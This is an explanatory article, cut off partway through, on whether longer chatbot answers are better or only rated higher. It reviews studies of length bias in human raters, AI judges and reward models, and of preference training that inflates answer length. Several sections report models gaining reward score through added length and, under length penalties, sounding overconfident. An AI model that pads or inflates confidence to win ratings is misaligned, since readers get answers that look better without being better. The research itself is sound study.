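# Are longer, more detailed chatbot answers better, or only judged better?

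## What would make a longer answer better, and not just rated higher?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, which their developers have trained further to answer questions in ways people like. Much of this further training uses comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People tend to pick the longer answer, as do language models when they are used as judges, and chatbots usually write longer answers after this training than before it. The length association is the tendency of longer answers to get higher ratings, whatever the cause. It may arise because a fuller answer can tell people more of what they need to know. It may also reflect length bias, a preference for the longer answer even when the useful content is the same.

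### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Preference training means training a chatbot to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first make a starting model, usually by training a language model on example answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing the text. Next they collect choices between answers and use them to build a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

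The record of each rater's choice contains the question, the answers, the winner and sometimes how strongly the rater preferred it, but seldom the reason. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the others the rater saw, and all of them may be wrong.

A reward model is typically a language model altered to output a single number. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

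P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which pushes winners' scores up and losers' scores down. The fitting doesn't use raters' reasons. If longer answers won more often in the recorded pairs, the model can predict the choices better by adding points for length, whether raters liked the extra words themselves or the information in them.

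In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual target as this score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty helps keep the chatbot from learning to write strange text that happens to score well.

A serious collection of human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so researchers and developers give many comparisons to an AI judge, a language model prompted to score answers or choose the better of two. Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also reprints an influential prompt for AI judges from the chat test MT-Bench. The prompt includes depth and "level of detail" among the factors to consider, then adds: "Do not allow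 the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." A judge following both instructions must reward detail while ignoring the length it adds.

Results from both human and AI judges usually appear as win rates, the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer a given answer or model. A chatbot whose answers win on 300 out of 500 questions has a win rate of 60%. The win rate does not show why raters preferred those answers.

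### Three explanations for one correlation

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) used four AI judges to compare summaries of 200 articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge reached a decision, although the average length gap between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. A result like that could arise in at least three ways.

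Perhaps the longer texts contained more of what the judges wanted. A summary with another dozen words can include a point that a shorter one leaves out. Singhal and colleagues are mostly critical of length in training, but they grant that it may be a legitimate goal because longer answers may be more informative.

Raters may instead take length as a sign of quality. If they can't or don't check every statement, they have to judge by appearance, and a long answer looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. Lambert also notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

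The remaining possibility is that newer models reason better and, for unrelated reasons, also write longer answers. Raters would then be rewarding the reasoning rather than the length.

Each explanation predicts that longer answers will have higher ratings, so collecting another million ratings would measure the correlation more precisely without showing its cause. The explanations can also all be partly true, in which case we need to know how much of the correlation each accounts for.

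Differences in model strength cannot fully explain why longer answers are rated higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares answers to the same medical questions while allowing for which model wrote each one. On one question set, a doubling of length was still associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the AI judges' rankings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar pattern in human ratings when they reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models. Even between two answers from the same model, the longer one tended to be rated higher, by 1.84 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of length. Neither analysis can tell whether the longer answers were more complete or only looked more complete.

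Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, a method for finding out what reward models respond to, describe the general problem. Suppose the gloomy answers in a dataset also contain more typos. Comparing the average scores of gloomy and cheerful answers will then measure the typos as well, and may show a large effect of mood on a reward model that is insensitive to mood. What researchers need is the average treatment effect, which for length is

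E[R(x, long version) − R(x, short version)]

Here R is the score, x is the question, E is the average over many questions, and the two versions differ only in length. Ordinary ratings don't include such pairs, so researchers have to create them by changing the length of an answer, or measure what readers got from the answers instead of using ratings.

### A constructed example: freezing rice

Take the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and three invented answers to it.

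- Bare (1 word): "Yes."
- Complete (45 words): "Yes. Cool the rice quickly in small portions and freeze it within an hour of cooking. Defrost it in the fridge and reheat it only once, until it is steaming hot all the way through. Cooked rice left at room temperature can cause food poisoning."
- Padded (90 words): "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice, and many people find it a handy thing to do. The key is to cool the rice quickly in small portions and freeze it within an hour of cooking. When you want to eat it, defrost it in the fridge and reheat it only once, until it is steaming hot all the way through. This matters because cooked rice left at room temperature can cause food poisoning. In short, the answer is yes, as long as you cool, freeze, defrost and reheat it properly."

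The advice follows published guidance. Healthwell, a public advice site in Northern Ireland, recommends small portions, chilling within an hour and reheating only once, because spores of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking. The instructions on freezing and defrosting follow a page that Beat the Budget, a recipe site, made with the UK's Food Standards Agency.

Suppose one model wrote all three answers. The explanations now predict different choices:

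| What raters reward | Bare or complete? | Complete or padded? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content they need | Complete | A tie, or complete |
| Length as a sign of quality | Complete | Padded |
| Only the other strengths of better models | No steady preference | No steady preference |

Comparing the bare answer with the complete one tests whether a rater rewards completeness. A rater who doesn't choose the complete answer is failing to reward useful content, but one who does may still have a length bias, because the complete answer is also 45 times as long. A stricter test would pad the bare "Yes" to 45 words with filler before comparing it with the complete answer. Comparing the complete answer with the padded one tests for length bias, because the two are content-matched, meaning they differ in length but not in useful content. Comparing the bare answer with the padded one mixes the two effects,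 much as everyday ratings do.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five AI judges on two sets of answer pairs. Fifty pairs set an answer against an expanded version nearly three times as long, which added elaboration but no new facts. Another 25 set a full answer against the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges nearly always chose the full answer over the cut one. On the expansions, three leaned towards the expanded answer, one leaned slightly against it and one was close to neutral. A judge can evidently recognise completeness and still reward padding. The cut answers were probably an easy test, since text that stops partway tends to look unfinished.

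It is hard to build a fair pair of answers that differ only in length, because something has to fill the extra space. The padded rice answer is both longer and chattier than the complete one, and some people may like the chattiness. A language model that rewrites an answer may also correct typos or tidy the formatting. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. For length, that would mean lengthening a short answer, shortening the result, and comparing the lengthened version with the shortened one, so that both have had the same tidying. The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and a friendly tone that appears only with lengthening would break that assumption.

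Pairs of answers that human raters call a tie are a rougher substitute for pairs built to match. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, includes cases where human annotators called a tie and the judge did not. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. This looks like length bias, but the evidence is weaker than it would be from matched pairs, because two answers can tie when each has a different strength.

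### Standards for a better answer

Accuracy is the first of several ways one rice answer can be better than another. An answer that recommended cooling the rice overnight in the pan would be dangerous however thorough it was. The Food Standards Agency tells caterers never to do this, since bacteria can start growing again if rice cools too slowly. Longer answers also make more statements, any of which can be wrong.

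Completeness is how much of what the asker needs is in the answer, so it depends on who is asking and can't be measured by counting facts. A professional cook who knows how to handle rice may want only the "Yes", which makes most of the 45-word answer padding. The Food Standards Agency's limit of 24 hours for cooked rice in the fridge is true and useful, but someone who has already decided to freeze the rice doesn't need it.

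A third standard is what readers understand or decide after reading the answer. Someone who asks whether cooked rice can be frozen and reads only "Yes" may freeze rice that has stood on the stove since last night. Researchers can test this by questioning readers or watching what they do, and the results may not be predictable from the text alone. A complete answer can fail because its one important warning is placed where readers miss it, and repetition that looks like padding might help them remember.

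Reading time counts against a longer answer. At 240 words a minute, the complete answer takes about 11 seconds to read and the padded one about 22. The difference hardly matters for a single answer, but it matters more to somebody who reads dozens a day or gets answers of a thousand words.

When these standards conflict, somebody has to weigh them. One view leaves that to users and defines "better" as what informed users prefer. There are good reasons for this view. Lambert asks which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and no fact settles that, so readers' preferences are about the only standard available. Users also know things that a researcher does not, such as whether they wanted reasons or only an instruction. Lambert argues that style has real value, and cites Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed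 models. Its answers had grown longer during preference training, and Lambert thinks the way they changed did help the raters. If that is right, a researcher who discounts votes for longer answers is overruling people about their own interests.

The difficulty is that readers are not always "informed". Someone who has never heard that rice can cause food poisoning will not notice that the bare answer lacks a warning, and cannot confirm the one-hour rule by reading it. Chen and colleagues use the lens model, a standard account of judgment in which people infer qualities they cannot observe from cues they can. In PRISM, participants perceived longer answers as somewhat more factual and informative (a standardised association of 0.09). The density of numbers and capitalised words, a rough measure of facts per hundred words, had almost no association with that perception (0.01). This suggests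 that length shapes the impression of being informed. It does not show that the participants were wrong, because the density measure is crude and a long answer can contain more facts in total without containing more per hundred words.

A defender of the view can reply that the better answer is the one people would prefer after checking. This keeps the definition, but ordinary ratings then no longer measure quality directly. How far they are off depends on how often the longer, more detailed answer is worse. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines AI judges of answers about images, which tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on the original test data, where the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly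 above guessing. Preference training may also make length and detail less reliable signs of quality, because it rewards whatever raises the score, and adding words is easier than adding something the asker needs.

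## How much of the gain from preference training comes from added length?

Preference training usually makes a chatbot's answers both longer and better liked, and the first change may explain much of the second. In October 2023 Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much. They used Llama-7B, a small open model that Meta had released earlier that year, and trained it on three collections of preferences:

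- WebGPT: 19,600 comparisons in which people judged answers to open-ended questions, such as why adults don't roll out of bed.
- Stack: 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
- RLCD: 40,000 pairs of chat replies that nobody judged. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and the other reply counts as the winner.

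The researchers built a separate reward model from each collection, then trained the chatbot to score higher on it using proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm. The average answer grew every time, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and from 203 to 257 on Stack. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 100 of them make about 75 English words.) The Stack answers had little room to grow because the researchers cut answers off at about 257 tokens.

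### Splitting the gain in score

To separate out the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues checked whether answers still scored higher after training when they compared only answers of similar length. They sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. Then they averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it, before and after combined. They call the result the non-length reward gain:

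Non-length reward gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (after_b − before_b)

Here after_b and before_b are the average scores in bucket b, n_b is the number of answers in that bucket, N is the total number of answers, and Σ sums over the buckets.

Suppose a starting model writes 80 short answers that score 0 on average and 20 long ones that score 1. After training, it writes 20 short answers that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1. Its average score has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But short and long answers each improved by only 0.1, so one seventh of the gain is not due to length. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

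| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in score | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On this measure, almost all of the WebGPT gain and nearly three quarters of the RLCD gain were associated with added length. The share was lower on Stack, possibly because answers there were already close to the length limit, so training had to raise the score some other way.

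The method is less reliable when training changes length a lot. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, and a bucket with answers from only one of the two models can't be used to compare them. The 2% therefore rests on the starting model's longest answers and the trained model's shortest, which may be unusual in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues repeated the measurement on models trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. On WebGPT, this model's answers averaged 120 tokens, so the lengths overlapped much more. The non-length share was 15.1%, but of a much smaller gain (0.20). The shares on Stack and RLCD were 56.5% and 19.1%. I would not rely on the exact figure of 2%, but the broader finding about WebGPT holds up.

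The measure also attributes to length the effects of everything that comes with it, including useful content. If a model went from answering "Yes" about freezing rice to giving the complete 45-word answer, the measure would attribute the whole improvement to length.

Two of the WebGPT samples that Singhal and colleagues print show how mixed in quality the added text can be. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model made much the same point, then went through discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and ended by calling it "mostly a matter of choice and comfort", which makes little sense for people who are asleep. The other question was multiple choice and asked which mixture a magnet can separate. The starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails,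 then explained in a long paragraph why the other options were wrong. Because the longer answer contained both the correction and the padding, sorting answers by length can't separate the two.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw out the reward model and trained the chatbot on a formula that looks only at length:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

Here len(y) is the number of tokens in answer y, and L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer that hits the target scores 1, and an answer half as long or 1.5 times as long scores 0.5. A correct answer and a nonsensical one of the same length get the same score. The researchers kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

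Another method, included for comparison, involved no further training. The starting model wrote eight answers to each question, and the longest was used. A panel of 12 simulated raters built on OpenAI's models compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model on 500 questions per collection.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary preference training | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
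| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 questions, a win rate has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. As far as these judges could tell, reward models trained on thousands of recorded preferences improved the chatbot no more than a rule for counting tokens did. This is strong evidence for the view that preference training mostly makes answers longer.

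The WebGPT column also supports a different reading, in which more than added length matters. The model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, 18 more than the starting model, and still won 56% of its comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers gave 141 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, the length-trained model again gave shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and won more often, 64% to 52%. If added length were all that mattered, the longest-of-eight answers should have done better on both, so training for length must have changed what the model wrote as well as how much.

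Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty leads the model to lengthen its answers with description instead of repetitive rambling. The starting model wouldn't normally ramble like that, so rambling incurs a large penalty, and adding description may be the way to fill the space with the smallest penalty. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell without the penalty, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Nobody checked whether the extra description was true or useful.

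Another problem is that the judges may favour length themselves, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. A simple preference for more words can't explain why the longest-of-eight answers did so poorly on WebGPT. But AI judges could still favour text that sounds detailed, and a model trained to fill space might learn to produce it. Neither point helps much on Stack, where merely picking the longest answer won 57%, because length, detail and the judges' preferences all predict the same result.

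### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

The recorded preferences favor longer answers only modestly. The longer answer was the preferred one in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models trained on these choices favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean that score rises in a straight line with length.

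To see how reward models come to favor length, Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' predictions on individual pairs of answers during training. On most pairs, the models never became confident. When they did, the rater had usually chosen the longer answer. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually preferred the longer answer and the rater the shorter one. The likely explanation is that raters' real reasons are hard to learn from noisy choices while length is easy, so a modest preference for longer answers in the data becomes the reward model's main criterion.

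The training algorithm doesn't automatically make answers longer. When Singhal and colleagues built a reward model for harmlessness, it slightly favoured shorter answers (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because a refusal is short and usually harmless, and training on it did not lengthen the answers. A more recent experiment, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), directly varied how much the reward favoured short or long answers. The task was to answer correctly rather than to please raters, and the uncorrected reward favoured short answers. Training on it cut answer length by 35%. As the researchers corrected the reward more strongly, the change in length moved to −4%, then +13%, then +34%. Neither shortening nor lengthening the answers in itself made them more correct.

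### Holding length down

If added length accounts for most of the gain, training that limits length should lose most of it. Singhal and colleagues tried several restraints during training: tripling the drift penalty, rescaling the scores to damp large swings, leaving overlong answers out of the updates, and taking points off for length. They also changed the reward model's training data. In one version, they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. In another, they rewarded relevance by adding pairs that compared an answer to the question with an answer to a different question.

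The table gives win rates against the ordinarily trained model, so 50% means no loss. A dash marks a combination with no usable result, usually because the score never rose during training.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 42% (100 tokens) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger drift penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaled scores | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
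| Long answers left out | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Points off for length | – | – | 44% (72) |
| Balanced data | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Added off-topic pairs | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |

Every restraint on the training step produced a lower reward model score than ordinary training did, but the effect on the judges' verdicts varied more. On WebGPT, rescaling the scores cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and lowered the win rate by one point, which is well within the margin of error. The extra hundred tokens in the ordinary model's answers had therefore given it a much higher reward model score but almost no advantage with the judges. On RLCD, every restraint caused a real drop in win rate, of six to nine points, even where the answers got no shorter.

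The model trained on balanced Stack data gave answers 42% shorter than the ordinary model's, and shorter even than the starting model's, yet they won 57% of the comparisons. The Stack preferences evidently reflected something besides length, and the reward model learned it once length no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted raters' choices barely better than chance (52.6%), and on RLCD it still favoured length almost as strongly as before.

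In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together on the same preferences. One was large, and the other was small and was given scrambled text, so that it could pick up little except simple patterns such as length. The two models made their predictions jointly, so the large one could learn whatever the small one could not capture. The researchers then discarded the small model and trained the chatbot with the large one. In one of their tests, the answers were 15% shorter than with ordinary training, and people preferred them by 57% to 43%, with ties split evenly. The human test used only a limited number of answers, but it is useful because most of this research relies on AI judges.

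### Comparing answers of equal length

Researchers can also keep the training the same and change the comparison. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this for TÜLU 2, a family of open chatbots. Its developers had used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs, without a reward model, making winning answers more likely and losing ones less likely. DPO also lengthens answers. When Singhal and colleagues tried it on their three collections, the average length rose from 100 tokens to 164, from 203 to 248 and from 59 to 68.

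The usual test, AlpacaEval, has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, which average 363 words. For their version, AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sets of answers, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares each TÜLU 2 answer with a GPT-4 answer in the same length range, so longer answers are compared with longer ones.

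| TÜLU 2 size | Average length, before and after DPO | Usual win rate | Length-matched win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 204, 283 | 3.60% to 8.33% (+4.73 points) | 5.84% to 9.04% (+3.20) |
| 13 billion | 193, 277 | 4.35% to 10.82% (+6.47) | 8.07% to 13.17% (+5.10) |
| 70 billion | 184, 267 | 7.34% to 15.67% (+8.33) | 10.94% to 17.90% (+6.96) |

Matching answer lengths shrinks TÜLU 2's gain from DPO, but most of the gain in percentage points remains, from 68% of it for the smallest model to 84% for the largest. The relative gain shrinks more. The usual win rate more than doubled at every model size, while the length-matched win rate rose by 55% to 64%. By either measure, a good part of the gain came from something other than added length.

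The ranges are 200 words wide, so longer answers could still have an advantage within each one. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers, and asking it for a set number of words may have made some references worse than its natural answers. The part of the gain that disappears with length matching may also include real improvement. If a TÜLU 2 answer grows by 80 words and adds something useful, it may be compared with a longer reference that has room for the same information. Matching by length therefore removes the advantage of being more complete as well as any advantage of only looking more complete.

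This result seems at odds with the 2% from WebGPT, but the two figures measure different things. Singhal and colleagues broke down the score of a reward model that depended heavily on length, while Hu and colleagues broke down the verdicts of a stronger outside judge on other models trained with other preferences. A chatbot can get most of its reward from length and still improve in other ways, as measured by the outside judge.

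### Newer reward models

The reward models of 2023 were small and often inaccurate, and developers have since worked hard on the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models at or near the top of the field and one older model. For each school maths problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rate the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions.

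The older model behaved much as the 2023 findings would suggest. It did no better than chance with the normal-length answers but often preferred the wordy correct answer to the wrong one, apparently because it was wordy. Several of the newer models instead scored wordy answers lower, sometimes by enough that a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they filtered the preference data to remove the bias toward length. On general requests, the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. This is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of 2023, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the answers and questions differed.

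Training with such reward models still makes answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strong reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests marked by an AI judge, the larger model's answers doubled in length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6.

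A reward model can show little preference for longer answers in a test and still double the length of a chatbot's answers in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation. Tests use a fixed collection of answers, but training keeps moving the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answer that were rare or missing in the test. A weak preference for length can add up over hundreds of rounds of training. The preference may also differ between maths problems, where a wordy solution gains nothing, and open requests, where there is always more to say.

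Li and colleagues also tested a restraint, and it worked far better than those of 2023. Most earlier methods subtract points for length. The trouble with subtraction is that a model can always earn points by being brief, however bad the answer. Li and colleagues multiply instead:

Adjusted reward = R × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

R is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the average covers several answers to the same question, and α sets how strongly length reduces the reward (0.33 in the main runs). An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Halving an average-length answer therefore adds about 0.10 if its reward is 0.9 but only about 0.01 if its reward is 0.1, so the model has little incentive to shorten bad answers.

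| Model and test | Starting model | Ordinary training | With the restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger Qwen3, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Larger Qwen3, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Smaller Qwen3, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Smaller Qwen3, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

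The larger model got its whole gain on Arena-Hard-Auto with seven extra tokens. This is about the best evidence available that a chatbot can win much higher ratings without writing more. Length may still have contributed to the ordinary model's score, because a model that is free to add words may reach 90 that way, while a restrained model may have to improve what it says. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score fell as its answers nearly tripled in length, so more words didn't always help. But some versions of that test penalize long answers, so the safer comparison is between the starting model and the restrained one, whose answers were roughly similar in length.

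Developers of released models have seen the same growth in length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that the winning answers in preference data are often much longer than the losing ones. For some of the Olmo 3 pairs, an AI judge that tended to prefer longer answers picked the winner. For others, the developers treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's, and large models write more. Chatbots trained on such pairs became much wordier. For the ordinary chat data, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens.

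Even with that limit, preference training almost doubled the smaller model's score on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, from 21.8 to 43.3. It also raised the same model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 65.1% to 79.6%. Those answers can be checked, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the gain. Longer answers may still have contributed, because the developers found that they help with reasoning tasks, where a model that writes out more steps is more likely to get the right result. The developers left the maths data out of the 100-token limit. When choosing between finished versions of the chat model, they looked at length and how the answers read as well as at the scores, and they considered a version with slightly lower scores because people trying it out liked it better.

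Penalizing length can do harm that an overall rating won't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used, and subtracted up to eight points from its score per 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz in which the model must supply the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, although multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. The model also stated more confidence in its answers (84% on average, up from 80%), and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The same training without the length penalty caused none of these changes.

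Their explanation is that a penalty on length discourages phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" because they add words. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so training that had made answers longer makes them sound more certain instead. It is unclear whether multiplying instead of subtracting would avoid the problem, because the chat scores that Li and colleagues report don't measure confidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, many of them aimed at length, and found that none reported enough to rule out one bias replacing another in this way.

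## How closely do people's ratings follow the length of an answer?

Preference training can exaggerate a liking for longer answers only if people's ratings already contain one. Counting how often the longer answer wins is a poor way to measure this preference, because people ask different questions, some raters are more generous than others, and better models may write more. Three analyses from autumn 2026 account for at least some of these differences. One uses the PRISM ratings from 2023, and the other two use votes from sites like Arena.

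### Comparing answers to the same question

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), each participant typed a question or remark, and up to four models answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number.

The researchers expected length to distort the ratings, so they told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. Even so, the median answer was 57 words long, and scores rose by about 2.7 points for every 100 extra characters. But that estimate pools all the answers and does not adjust for who asked, what they asked or which model replied.

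Chen and colleagues removed much of this problem by comparing each answer only with the others in the same conversation. Their analysis covers 29,347 opening answers and describes each score as a sum:

Score = α + Σ (β × feature) + μ + π + error

Here α is a constant for the conversation, μ is a constant for the model that wrote the answer, and π is a constant for the answer's position on the screen. The features are 12 measurements of the text, such as its length, and each β is the number of points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in its feature.

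The conversation constant, α, is the most important adjustment because it keeps differences between raters and questions from looking like an effect of length. Suppose a generous rater asks for a recipe, gets two long answers and gives them 90 and 80. A harsher rater asks for the capital of Peru, gets two short answers and gives them 40 and 30. If the ratings are pooled, the long answers score 50 points higher on average. Within each conversation, the gap is only 10 points, and α accounts for the difference between the conversations.

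| Feature | Points per standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the question | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest of the 12 associations with ratings, but ratings still followed it only loosely. In a typical conversation, the best and worst answers were 52 points apart, and a difference of one standard deviation in length went with a difference in score of about a tenth of that range. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on screen alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding length and four other features raised this to 23.1%.

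After the opening answers, each participant continued with the model they had rated highest and scored two versions of each later reply. Comparing these versions removes differences between models, and the association with length fell to the 1.84 points mentioned earlier. Differences between models may not explain the whole drop because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, two replies from one model are more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and people give them closer scores.

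Some of these results fit the view that people were rewarding completeness. Ratings rose more with answer length when the question was longer (1.38 extra points per standard deviation of question length), and longer questions usually need fuller answers. They also rose more with length on controversial subjects than in conversations where people could talk about anything (1.68 extra points), and controversial subjects have more sides to cover. Participants perceived longer answers as covering more viewpoints.

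Denser answers, by the crude measure of numbers and capitalised words described earlier, were not rated higher. This fits less well with the idea that raters want information and dislike padding, since such raters should prefer the denser of two equally long answers.

### What people said they wanted

Participants also typed comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched these for remarks about length. At least once, 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Similarly, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. The true shares are probably higher, because the search missed roughly four in five of the requests that a human reader found in a sample. One would also expect this imbalance when models are instructed to stay under 50 words, so it is weak evidence of what people would ask of a chatbot that writes 500.

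Participants who had asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. The pattern held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. If the relationship is linear, someone who asked for brevity every time would give length almost no weight, though few participants asked nearly that often. The result suggests that people who reward length are at least partly aware of wanting it.

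Before the conversations, participants rated how much they valued seven qualities in general, including factuality and helpfulness. The relative importance they gave these qualities had no detectable relation to how much their ratings favored longer answers.

People also differed a good deal in how much weight they gave to length. The average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17, on a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores. If those weights follow a normal curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But each person's weight varied just as much between conversations, so half a dozen conversations aren't enough to identify the people who prefer shorter answers.

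### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for a new experiment. By then, 32% used chatbots daily, up from 5% in 2023. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed them four answers to an opening question and asked which they preferred. Each additional 100 characters, or about 17 words, multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. If four answers each had a 25% chance, making one 100 characters longer would raise its chance to about 34%.

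Two of the four models had received preference training on the 2023 PRISM ratings. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the model they started from. The training therefore made answers longer, even though the rated answers were written under a 50-word limit. Participants preferred both trained models to the original, but by much less once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length.

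A language model also scored the answers on a ten-point scale for specificity, meaning concrete, tailored content rather than generic remarks. Among answers of equal length, each extra point of specificity went with 4.88 more points in people's ratings. The corresponding figure for flattery and excessive agreement was 2.25. Longer answers tended to be more specific, so specificity probably explains some of the raw association between length and ratings. This supports the idea that longer answers really are more complete, although nobody checked whether the specific details were correct.

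### Votes between two answers

When a visitor to a site like Arena votes, the question and the voter are the same for both answers, so neither needs a statistical correction. The models still differ, and the usual analysis estimates their strengths with the same formula as a reward model, plus a term for style:

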